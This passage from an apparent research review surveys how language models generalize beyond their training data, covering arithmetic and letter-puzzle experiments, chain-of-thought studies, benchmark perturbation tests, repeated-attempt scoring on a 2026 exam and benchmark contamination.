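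A model that scores 0% can therefore still be following a consistent rule, and anyone who knew the rule could have predicted every wrong answer. Nobody could have inferred that rule from the model's in-distribution score of 100%.

These early experiments on arithmetic in transformers used one training length and one format, and other researchers were already changing both. Xu and colleagues mention work by Jelassi and colleagues (2023), who encoded the distances between digits instead of their absolute positions and also added some longer examples to the training data. In 2024 Cho and colleagues introduced position coupling, which builds the structure of addition into the position labels, so that the hundreds digits of both numbers, for example, share a label. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) cites this work as evidence that transformers generalize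 strongly in arithmetic only with such built-in help. The layout of the data also matters. The step-by-step format let Kraus and colleagues' transformers solve parity at twice the training length. The 0% result therefore applies to a particular training set and encoding, and does not establish a limit on what transformers can learn about addition.

### The dispute over chain of thought

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. Zhao and colleagues asked whether models trained on such chains can carry out the steps in new problems or only reproduce sequences like those in training. To find out, they built DataAlchemy, a set of letter puzzles for training models from scratch.

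The puzzles use two main operations, labelled "replace" and "move" in the table below. "Replace" changes each letter to the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Move" puts the first letter at the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each puzzle names two operations, and the model has to write the string after the first operation and then the final answer.

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Intermediate string correct | Answer correct |
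| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| replace–replace, replace–move, move–replace | move–move | 100% | 0.01% |
| replace–move, move–replace, move–move | replace–replace | 100% | 0.01% |
| replace–move | move–replace | 0% | 100% |
| move–replace | replace–move | 0% | 100% |

On pairs that were in the training data, the models wrote the whole chain correctly every time. In the last two rows, they reached the right answer through the wrong intermediate string. This is possible because the order of the two operations doesn't affect the result (APPLE becomes CCYRN either way). These models would get full marks on a benchmark that checked only final answers.

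The first two rows are the main evidence that the models could not combine steps they knew. Zhao and colleagues explain that the models fell back on the most similar pair from training, but the design made that mistake hard to avoid. In the training data for the first row, "move" is always followed by "replace", so the rule "after moving, replace" fits the data as well as "do whatever the puzzle names second". With only two operations, withholding one pair always creates a false pattern of this kind. With ten, nine different operations could follow "move" in training, and the false rule would not fit. The result is more like the missing thousands digit than a general inability to combine steps.

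In two harder tests, the puzzles included an operation that was absent from training, and the models got 0% of the chains right. These tests are less informative, since no learner could know what an unfamiliar name stands for.

Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or remove letters to make them four letters long. Models trained only on puzzles with a given number of operations failed on puzzles with a different number. Stray tokens in the question reduced accuracy, especially among the letters or the names of the operations. The pattern was similar for models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and for two existing models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, after fine-tuning (further training) on the puzzles.

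Fine-tuning quickly repaired the failures, even when only about 15 in 100,000 fine-tuning examples were of the missing kind. Zhao and colleagues take this as support for their view that success depends on having seen similar patterns. The result also suggests that the model had already learned most of what it needed.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that the test loss is at most the training loss plus 2BΔ and a sampling term. B is the largest possible loss, and Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Four-letter and five-letter strings do not overlap, so Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss. Like the general bounds for large networks, this bound is compatible with both complete success and complete failure, so the paper's argument depends on its experiments.

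In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke makes three objections to the paper. The first is that the puzzles require only computation. A reasoning model often considers several approaches and writes something like "wait" before abandoning one, but a model that has learned only to transform letters cannot do this. The second is that the models are too small, with about 600,000 parameters by his account. The third is that people also reason badly outside their own fields, and the paper doesn't compare models with people.

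The objection about backtracking seems the strongest, because large reasoning models backtrack and the toy models could not. The objection about size is only partly right, since Zhao and colleagues' experiments include much larger models. But fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model to transform letters in a fixed format does not test how it would reason without prescribed steps. The comparison with people bears on whether "mirage" is a fair word. It matters less for deciding whether to trust a model on unfamiliar inputs, since the model's failures are no less harmful if people have similar ones.

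More recent work has found conditions under which written steps do carry over. In Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, the model learns only from single steps. Each training example contains the current state of a problem and the next step, and the model never receives a complete chain or a question paired with its final answer. Liang and colleagues prove that

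loss on the whole problem ≤ C × (sum of the losses on the individual steps)

where C depends on the number of tokens in a step but not on the number of steps. The reason is that the final answer can be wrong only if some step is wrong. If each of 50 steps fails 0.1% of the time, the chain fails at most 5% of the time. C appears because the theorem has to convert the loss used in training into a rate of wrong steps.

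The theorem requires each step of the long problem to resemble steps in the training data. If the steps come from a different distribution, the bound gains an extra term for each one, which plays the same role as the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' inequality. The written state must also contain everything needed for the next step. In Liang and colleagues' experiments with sequences of symbols, models trained with intermediate steps generalized from short or restricted chains to longer, unfamiliar ones, while models trained without them did not. Writing out the current state explicitly was crucial to this generalization. Liang and colleagues report the same conclusion on GSM8K, a benchmark of primary-school word problems.

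Liang and colleagues' theorem is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' results. The models in the first row of the table were trained on "move" as the first operation and as the second, but never on one "move" followed by another. The second step was itself unfamiliar, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover this case.

The training examples can also be simple if they are of the right kind. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes a transformer trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded only for correct final answers. It trained on problems needing at most four reasoning steps and generalized to problems needing up to eleven. The format of the steps also matters. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports experiments in which models planned routes on maps with lakes as obstacles. Under two difficult shifts,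 models that wrote both coordinates and descriptions did substantially better than models that wrote only one of these or no steps at all. Steps resembling A*, a standard search algorithm, also worked well.

### From toy models to large ones

A toy model can prove that something is possible. Xu and colleagues' addition model proves that a transformer can score perfectly on new inputs from the training distribution and zero just outside it. Toy models are also good for finding causes. When the missing digit moves from the thousands place to the tens place and the error moves with it, the missing digit almost certainly caused the error.

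Toy experiments are much less useful for estimating how often frontier models fail, because that depends on which gaps remain in those models' training data. Web text contains numbers of many lengths, so it gives a model many training examples in which the thousands digit matters. If 15 examples in 100,000 can repair a failure, a very large and varied training set has probably repaired many such failures by accident. Gaps are more likely to survive where the relevant examples are very rare, or where two things almost always occur together. Toy experiments indicate what kinds of gap to look for, but researchers still have to check the large model for them.

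Zhao et al. and Xu et al. both suggest that their results may extend to large models, partly because the failures persisted as they increased model size. But they held the training data fixed, whereas developers of larger models usually add data as well, and the padding argument implies that more varied data would help. Even a model with a hundred times as many parameters couldn't learn the role of a thousands digit that is always zero in its training data. Persistent failure across model sizes is therefore expected if the data has a gap, and it does not imply that a frontier model has the same gap.

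Pretraining also affects what a model learns from later examples. A model that has learned to add long numbers from web text might keep that ability when developers fine-tune it on three-digit sums, whereas a model that starts from random weights has no earlier arithmetic ability to keep.

### Harder problems, new combinations and new strategies

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, took the compromise of controlling the last stage of training. They wrote 40 generators that produce mathematics problems of adjustable difficulty and compute the answers automatically. With these they built three kinds of test:

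- Harder instances of a familiar problem. For example, the model trains on counting the rectangles inside an octagon and has to count those inside a 12-sided figure.
- New combinations of skills. The model trains separately on finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and on finding the roots of a polynomial, and then has to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.
- Problems that need a new strategy, because the one from training fails or becomes impractical.

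One of the problems in the last group is the equation x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0. In training, the model learns to solve polynomial equations by trying fractions built from the divisors of the first and last coefficients. No such fraction solves this equation. It can be solved with elementary algebra once someone thinks of substituting x = t − 2/t, which turns it into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4. This is a quadratic equation in t⁵ with the solutions 8 and −4, and either one gives x = ⁵√8 − ⁵√4, or about 0.196.

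Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 problems for each test. They compared its accuracy before and after training. The table gives some of the results.

| Test | Problems like those in training | New problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harder logic puzzles | 30% → 91% | 30% → 83% |
| Harder geometry problems | up 31 points | up 8 points |
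| Combined skills | Rotating polygons: 13% → 69%; matching patterns: 6% → 16% | Typically up less than 6 points |
| Matrix-rank problems needing a new strategy | up 56 points | 70% → 40% |

Training improved accuracy on somewhat harder problems, but unevenly. For greatest common divisors, accuracy at the third level of difficulty rose from 6% to 10% after training on the first two levels. At the fifth level, it remained at 3% even after training on the first four. On problems that combine skills, Sun and colleagues found larger gains of 7.5 to 15 points for a few pairs of closely related skills, but the gains mostly shrank or disappeared when one or both skills were replaced.

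On most problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy after training was low, often 0%. Only one setting showed a notable gain, of 10 points, and there the model still used the old strategy and solved only variants simple enough for it to work. The fall in the last row of the table is more worrying. Before training, the model could solve 70% of those problems, so training on a familiar method seems to have displaced a better one.

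OMEGA's combinations are harder than those in Liang and colleagues' theorem, which may explain the difference in results. The theorem applies to new problems in which the model has practised each step. For OMEGA, Sun and colleagues chose problems that a model could not solve by applying two skills one after the other. For example, a model can know how to divide integers and factor polynomials without knowing that the same division procedure works on polynomials.

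Sun and colleagues also gave the problems to four leading reasoning models of early 2025 (DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini) without further training. Accuracy was near 100% on the easiest level and fell towards zero as difficulty rose. The models' training data are undisclosed, so the drop could reflect difficulty as much as unfamiliarity. The comparison before and after training separates the two better because it uses the same problems both times.

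DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning suggests that lack of skill was not the only reason it failed. On matrix-rank problems it got wrong, it spent about 65% of its text on calculation at the easiest level and less than 40% at the hardest, and guesses made up much of the difference. Its calculations were, if anything, more accurate on the harder problems. In about 38% of wrong responses at the easiest level, it had reached the right answer and then changed it. These percentages are approximate because another model, o4-mini, labelled the reasoning. Allowing more attempts helped on easy and moderate problems, but on the hardest version of one counting problem the models failed every time.

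These scores come from models from early 2025 and a short training run on a small one, so they don't show the limits of models in late 2026. The distinction between harder instances, new combinations and new strategies will probably remain useful after the scores are out of date, because it separates failures that a single accuracy figure would combine.

### Benchmark-like data and broad data

If a model's failures depend on what its training data leave out, developers may worsen them by choosing data that resemble popular benchmarks. *Benchmark Shadows* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark shadow as a gain on targeted tests without a proportional gain in broader ability. This can happen even when no test questions leak into the training data, because the data concentrate on the tests' topics and formats.

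To study the effect, Zou and colleagues trained a model with 600 million parameters from scratch on about 1.2 trillion tokens, under four conditions:

- Condition A used broad, varied data throughout.
- Condition B used the same data with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) that stayed high instead of falling.
- Condition C replaced the first half of the data with a random tenth of it, repeated ten times.
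- Condition D used another model to rewrite the first half in simpler, more common wording, and to translate all computer code into JavaScript.

C and D returned to the broad data for the second half of training. They were meant to imitate repetition and loss of variety, two side effects of choosing data with benchmarks in mind, but neither used data that resembled an actual benchmark.

Zou and colleagues examined the four models' weights, which a transformer stores in large tables called matrices. They did not compare the models on benchmarks or unfamiliar questions. For each matrix they calculated α, a measure of how its values are structured, with 2 to 6 commonly considered healthy. At the end of training, α was in this range for 78.6% of the matrices in A, 81.3% in C and 77.2% in D. They conclude that the model recovers from repetition but that early loss of variety has a lasting effect.

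A and D differ by only 1.4 percentage points, or three of the 224 such matrices in a model of this design. Condition B, which had the same data as A, ended at 61.2%, so the learning rate affected this measure far more than the choice of data did. Zou and colleagues also found irregularities in D's upper layers, mostly in the attention heads, and these are better evidence that the data had some effect. It remains unclear whether D would have done worse on unfamiliar questions.

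In another experiment in the paper, which did include benchmark scores, Zou and colleagues removed repeated instructions from the training data of a model that handles images and text. Average scores rose in four of five test categories, yet the share of matrices with α in the healthy range fell from 61.6% to 58.9%. Judging by α alone, one would have wrongly concluded that the model had got worse, so it seems unwise to treat α as a substitute for testing.

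Their comparison of existing models is suggestive, but as usual the models' training data is unknown. AndesVL-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B, which are similar in size, scored 96% and 95.3% on DocVQA, a test of answering questions about documents. On DynaMath, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, they scored 21.2% and 65.3%. The comparison doesn't show whether benchmark-like training data caused this gap, because the two models also differ in many other ways.

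The general worry remains plausible, and the experiments on addition and letter puzzles support it better than *Benchmark Shadows* does. A direct test would be to train two models with the same budget, one on benchmark-like data and one on broad data, and compare them on the benchmark and on unfamiliar questions.

### Whether one unfamiliar test predicts another

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a model's success on one unfamiliar dataset predicts its success on others. They used the task on which McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT had diverged, judging whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned models from two open families, OPT and OLMo2, with up to 32 billion parameters, on 32 to 128 examples from one of two standard datasets, SNLI or MNLI. They then tested each model on seven datasets it had not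 been fine-tuned on.

After fine-tuning on 128 SNLI examples, the largest OPT and OLMo2 models had similar accuracy on SNLI but quite different accuracy on other tests. Chance accuracy is 50% on every test.

| Test | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

Someone who tested only on MNLI would think that both models generalized well and that OPT was slightly better. SciTail, which is based on science questions, would make OPT look much better. On PAWS, where the paired sentences share most of their words, OPT did no better than guessing.

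Scores on two unfamiliar datasets both tend to rise as a model learns the task, so correlating them directly would be misleading. Boglioni and colleagues therefore removed the effect of in-distribution accuracy. They tested each model at many points during fine-tuning and, for each unfamiliar dataset, fitted a curve that predicts the model's accuracy from its accuracy on the familiar dataset. For example, if the curves predict 70% on one unfamiliar dataset and 60% on the other, but the model scores 74% and 57%, the differences are +4 and −3 percentage points. The correlation between the two sets of differences is called a partial correlation. It is positive if the model tends to beat both predictions at the same time, and negative if it tends to do better than expected on one dataset when it does worse than expected on the other.

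They found no consistent pattern. The same two datasets could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations did not become stronger in larger models, and fine-tuning on SNLI rather than MNLI made little difference. The version that Boglioni and colleagues published in July 2026 adds the SmolLM family of models and reaches the same conclusion.

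This result concerns changes during fine-tuning, which may be partly noise. OPT's accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose and fell unpredictably as training continued, although OLMo2's did not. The result is also compatible with a broader tendency for models that score higher on familiar data to score higher on unfamiliar data, because the method removes that effect. All the experiments used one task, and Boglioni and colleagues could not rule out that the models' pretraining data included some of the test data.

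For that task at least, once in-distribution accuracy is known, a model's success on one unfamiliar dataset is weak evidence of how it will perform on another. A developer who expects several kinds of shift would do better to test for each than to rely on a single out-of-distribution score.

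## Tests that alter benchmark questions

Researchers who cannot control a model's training data can still alter the test questions. They change the numbers, names, wording or layout without changing the reasoning needed, then compare the model's accuracy on the original and altered questions.

Numbers are the easiest part of a question to change, because a formula gives the new answer. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an example from GSM8K, a benchmark of primary-school word problems. In the question, Natalia sells some clips in April and fewer in May, and the model has to find the total.

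| Version | April | May | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Template | a | a ÷ d | a + a ÷ d |
| Original question | 48 | half as many | 72 |
| Variant | 30 | a fifth as many | 36 |

A model that has learned to solve a type of problem should get both the original question and the variant right. If it gets only the original right, it may have memorised the answer or relied on a cue that the variant lacks. It may also have failed because the new numbers make the arithmetic harder, because the rewriting introduced a mistake, or because it answers either version correctly only some of the time and missed the variant by chance. How much one can learn from such a study depends mostly on how well it rules out these last three explanations.

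### Changing the numbers

Much of the current work goes back to *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated new versions from them. In that study, adding one clause that only seemed relevant could cut accuracy by up to 65%, according to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026).

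Smaller drops on a test of this size are hard to interpret. If a model's true accuracy is 90%, its score on any 100 questions has a 95% margin of error of 5.9 points, so its scores on different sets of new versions would vary by several points even if changing the numbers had no effect. The new numbers may also be larger, which makes the arithmetic harder whether or not the problem is familiar.

Neither objection can account for a drop of 65%, but that is the largest drop among models that are now more than two years old. Later models seem harder to distract. When Golsefid inserted irrelevant sentences into the same 100 questions, only one of four models, GPT-4o-mini, fell below 80% of its normal accuracy.

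Barker and colleagues tried to avoid making the arithmetic harder by keeping the new numbers small. They also automated the rewriting. A language model extracts the formula behind a question, and software checks that the formula gives the original answer. The model then proposes new values, and the software computes the new answer. Finally, the model lists the phrases that have to change, and the software replaces exactly those phrases.

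The procedure started from 2,000 GSM8K questions. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, answered 1,885 of them correctly, and the procedure turned 732 of these into variants that passed every check.

| Model | Accuracy on the 2,000 originals | Accuracy on the 732 variants | Reported drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.4% | 74.2% | 25.8 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 83.0% | 80.6% | 19.4 points |
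| GPT-OSS 120B | 94.3% | 87.8% | 12.2 points |

The reported drops are measured from 100% because GPT-OSS had answered all the source questions correctly, but the other two models may not have. The drops are only about 7, 2 and 6 points when measured from each model's own score on the original questions.

These smaller figures probably understate the effect, because questions that GPT-OSS can solve and software can rewrite are likely to be easier than average. Results on MAWPS, another arithmetic benchmark, suggest this too. DeepSeek-R1 scored 88.4% on the MAWPS originals and 96.6% on the variants, and changing the numbers can hardly have made the questions that much easier. The true drop on GSM8K is therefore probably between the two sets of figures. Asking all three models the 732 original questions again would narrow that range, even for GPT-OSS, since a model may get a question wrong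 on a second attempt after getting it right once.

All three models scored between 96.6% and 100% on the variants of MAWPS and MultiArith, a third arithmetic benchmark. Barker and colleagues attribute these high scores to the shorter and more regular questions in those benchmarks. Flawed variants could also contribute to the difference from GSM8K. The procedure lost 61% of the source questions on GSM8K, compared with 6% on MAWPS and 4% on MultiArith, so the GSM8K variants are also the most likely to contain mistakes that the checks missed.

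### Asking one problem many times

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) dealt with chance and difficulty by studying one very easy problem in depth. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. They wrote four versions with different values of N and M, none above 7, and gave each model every version at least 30 times per prompt style.

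The June 2023 release of GPT-4 answered one version of the problem correctly almost every time and another almost never. With 60 attempts per version, the margin of error is at most 13 points, so chance cannot account for a difference of nearly 100 points. The pattern was similar when the prompt allowed only a bare answer and when it encouraged careful thinking. On a benchmark that contained only one of these versions, GPT-4 could have scored near 0% or near 100% on the problem, depending on which version was used.

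To find the cause of the errors, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the description of the family and changed the final question. They asked how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, and how many girls there are in total, which is also M + 1. Models answered all versions of these control questions without large swings in accuracy, so they could evidently parse the description, add small numbers and count Alice as a girl. But they did not reliably include Alice among her brother's sisters, and whether they did depended on numbers that should have made no difference.

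Models that reason before answering did clearly better on average. Even s1.1 32B, made by fine-tuning an existing model on a small set of worked solutions to unrelated problems, did better than conventional models. But o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 still did much better on some versions than on others. These were leading reasoning models in late 2024 and early 2025, and it is unclear whether current ones still vary this much.

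A single problem can show that such swings occur but not how common they are. It also stops being a useful test once it becomes widely known. After fine-tuning on examples of the problem, Llama 3.1 8B went from failing it to solving it across the variations, and a model whose training data included the problem could improve in the same way.

### Spelling, layout and wording

Most studies test models on many questions, once or a few times each. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied four kinds of change to six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. They tested eight models, and the table shows how many percentage points four of them lost.

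| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors within the text, such as typos, split words or extra spaces | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 21.6 |
| Added material, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

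Errors within the text lowered every model's score. Paraphrases change far more of the text than typos do, but they lowered scores by less than 1.3 points for every model except GPT-5. Stray characters, by contrast, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21.6 points. The amount of visible change is therefore a poor predictor of the effect on scores.

The paraphrase results may understate how much rewording can lower scores. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model may standardise the wording and so make a question easier. People's rewordings could be more awkward. GPT-5's larger losses may not be typical of that model, since it ran with minimal reasoning to save computation.

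Each figure in the table is the loss under the most damaging change in its group, averaged over the six benchmarks. A typical change lowers scores less. For example, typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by about 2%.

Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the form of the question. The brittleness score is the share of the variance that lies between different forms of the same question, rather than between questions. A model with 50% accuracy would score 0 if it got the same half of the questions right in every form, and 1 if it got every question right in half of its forms. The score was roughly a half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

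Each model answered each form only once, so this score includes changes that would have happened if the model had answered the same question twice. Romanou and colleagues therefore treat it as an upper bound on the effect of form. The same caution applies to their finding that a single kind of change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, because models with similar scores change places easily. When the prompts included worked examples, even the mildest changes reordered the models on about half of the tasks. Without a repeat of the unaltered test, it is hard to say how much of this was chance.

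Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to write out its reasoning raised its accuracy but made it only slightly more robust to typos, missing small words and extra spaces. These changes lowered its accuracy by an average of 2.4 points with written reasoning and 2.8 points without it.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Badly Generalize*, changed only the length of the answer options in MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a very small model, scored 60 on the original test and between 36 and 89 on the altered versions. The models they tested tended to prefer longer options, so the score presumably rose when the right option was the longest and fell when a wrong one was. The 29-point rise is good evidence of a shortcut, because making the questions harder could not have caused it. GPT-4o's loss of 25 points when they changed the type of problem is more ambiguous, because a new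 type may be harder in itself or offer less chance of guessing correctly.

### Conflicting instructions and impossible premises

Golsefid compared seven kinds of change, at up to five levels of severity, on the 100 questions behind *GSM-Symbolic*. Of the 5,673 altered questions, 4,473 passed automatic checks. She tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4-mini, a small open model from Microsoft.

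Surface changes barely lowered the scores of the two strongest models. On the unaltered questions, o4-mini scored 98% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 94%. After paraphrasing, spelling noise, new formatting, irrelevant sentences or padding, they scored at least 96% and 91% respectively, on a measure that gives more weight to heavily altered questions. The weaker models were vulnerable to particular changes. Phi-4-mini fell from 72% to 47% with spelling noise, and GPT-4o-mini fell from 89% to 65% with padding.

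All four models did worse when Golsefid appended an instruction that conflicted with the task. Scores ranged from 87% for o4-mini to 56% for Phi-4-mini. The added instructions ran from a mild suggestion to a fake administrator's command. She counted only the answer to the original problem as correct. It is debatable whether a model that obeys an explicit command to do something else has failed at reasoning, so these figures probably reflect how models rank instructions more than how well they do arithmetic.

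The seventh change made the question unanswerable, so the right response was to object. The models objected 92% to 95% of the time when essential information was missing and 78% to 90% of the time when the question cited fabricated evidence. When the question rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini objected only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise worked through the arithmetic. Phi-4-mini, the weakest model at ordinary questions, objected to these impossible premises 47% of the time.

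The prompt asked for a numerical answer, which may have discouraged objections, but this cannot be the whole explanation because the models did object to missing information under the same prompt. A likelier reason is that they can still calculate an answer when a premise is impossible, but not when a number is missing. A benchmark with only answerable questions would not reveal this weakness. The percentages are rough because GPT-4o-mini graded the responses, including its own, and the test had only 389 unanswerable questions across five types.

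### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Golsefid's models are well behind those of late 2026. The most detailed test of current models is Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It tested 18 models without tools on 544 elementary prompts, 316 of which included an image.

The prompts come in 136 families, each with a seed and three variants. In one family, every image contains words in coloured letters. The seed asks for the colour of the second letter of each word. The variants use other images and ask for the colours of the third letters, the vowels or the second consonants. Each seed had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a frontier model's failure on it had to look absurd.

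Each model answered each prompt six times, which lets Kelly and colleagues separate two quantities that a single accuracy figure combines. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed is pass^k. If c of n attempts were right, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

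Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly five times out of six. Its pass@1, or ordinary accuracy, is 83%. Its pass@4 is 100%, because any four of the six attempts include a right answer. Its pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%, because only five of the fifteen possible sets of four attempts leave out the wrong answer. pass@k is useful when someone can check the answers and keep a good one, as with a computer-checked proof, while pass^k is useful when nobody checks them.

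Kelly and colleagues score a whole family by multiplying its four pass^4 values, so a model has to give 16 right answers. The five best models had a pass@1 of 96% to 98% but averaged only 85.8% on this family score.

### How much the variants matter

The family score of 85.8% counts a family of four prompts as correct only if the model answers each prompt correctly on all four attempts. If all 16 attempts were independent and each had a 97% chance of being right, the expected score would be 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%. The models did much better than this because their results on any one prompt are consistent, and they get most prompts right every time. The score isn't comparable with 0.97⁴, or 88.5%, which is the chance of getting four independent prompts right with one attempt at each.

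A fairer baseline, which Kelly and colleagues also use, is pass^4 raised to the fourth power. It keeps each model's consistency on individual prompts and assumes only that success on one prompt is unrelated to success on the other three in its family.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^4, single prompt | Expected if the four prompts were unrelated | Actual family score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 90.4% | 92.4% |
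| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 84.2% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 83.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 77.4% | 80.5% |

The actual scores are only 2 to 3 points above the baseline, and across the top 12 models the difference is 1.9 to 7.8 points. Four prompts drawn at random from the whole benchmark would therefore have produced nearly the same score as four from the same family. The fall from 97% to 85.8% comes mainly from requiring more correct answers, so by itself it is not evidence that rewording confuses the models.

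The difference is small because most failures are isolated. If a model lacked the skill that a family tests, it would tend to fail several of the family's prompts together, and the actual family score would be well above the baseline. For the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one prompt, and the model answered the other three correctly on all six attempts.

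These failures are mostly consistent, at least for the best model. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 is 97.9% and its pass^4 is 97.5%, so it gets almost every prompt either right in all four attempts or wrong in all four. It fails about 11 of the 544 prompts every time, and asking again would seldom help. Averaged over all 18 models, consistent failures account for roughly half of the shortfall in the family score and inconsistent ones for the rest.

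Kelly and colleagues conclude that frontier models rarely lack the underlying ability, because the top models almost always get at least one of a family's 16 answers right. That test is weak, because a model that can never solve one of the prompts still passes if it solves another. GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining failures look more like small, specific gaps in ability than like unreliability.

Some of these gaps may arise because particular prompts are hard for many models. In families where at least three models failed, 61% of the failed attempts fell on one prompt, compared with 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models failed 78 of 108 attempts at that variant and 11 of 324 at the other three prompts combined. The variant had passed a manual check for clarity, so something about it is probably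 difficult for models in general. If each model were sensitive to different accidents of wording, the failures would probably be more scattered.

Errors in reading an image made up 73% of wrong answers. The model often miscounted objects or misjudged a position or direction. Extra reasoning helped little with these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

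In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, or accepted a false premise. For example, it gave the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had changed. These cases are the closest to the failures in the training experiments, where a model applied a rule that fitted its old data to a question that needed a different rule. Another model, Claude Fable 5.2, sorted the wrong answers by cause to produce the percentages. Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the sorting and agreed on 84% of cases.

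### How the researchers chose the questions

Models would almost certainly score higher on a random sample of easy questions than on the exam, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models had failed. They kept a seed only if at least one of five models on a calibration panel failed it at least once in four attempts. They then kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it.

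The selection is less of a problem for comparing seeds with variants, because both had to pass a similar test. Among the top 12 models, pass^4 scores on seeds and variants differ by at most 4.5 points. The selection also affects the newest models less directly, since 16 of the 18 came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts. Progress has been fast, with GPT-6.2 Astra reaching a family score of 92.4%, compared with 54.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model that was not on the panel.

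The prompts are also harder for people than the exam's name suggests. Four people attempted each seed without a calculator or other tools, and Kelly and colleagues kept the seeds that at least three of them solved. On those seeds, individual accuracy was 90.8%, lower than the pass@1 of each of the top 12 models. People did worst on mathematics and logic and best on images, roughly the reverse of the models. Nobody measured people's consistency over a whole family. If their errors were independent, people who attempted each prompt once would get all four in a family right about 68% of the time.

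Faulty questions are a serious risk in all these studies. After the test on people, Kelly and colleagues still discarded 115 of 251 families (46%) because a prompt was ambiguous, a reference answer was wrong, a variant had changed the task, or the automatic grading was unreliable. Golsefid's checks rejected 21% of her candidates. Without such checks, many apparent model failures would be the researchers' mistakes. The checks seem to have worked well for the exam, since Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the wrong answers and judged only 3% of them possibly correct.

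It is harder to rule out that a valid variant is more difficult than the original question. Finding the second consonant in a word takes slightly more work than finding the second letter, and a misspelt question takes more effort to read. Romanou and colleagues had a language model check samples of every kind of change, and three people also checked the riskiest kinds. In 99.8% of cases, the altered question kept all the information needed to answer it. This shows that the question could still be answered, but not that it was as easy as before. Kelly and colleagues gave people the seeds but not the variants, so it is unknown whether the spatial variant that 15 models failed is also harder for people.

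## Leaked benchmark questions and tests on new ones

A model that does worse on altered questions may have memorised the originals. Benchmark questions are hard to keep out of training data because many benchmark builders take them from public sources and then publish the benchmark online. Copies, solutions and discussions spread across the web, where developers collect training data. A developer who removes every copy of the benchmark may still leave in the sources of its questions.

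### Searching the training data

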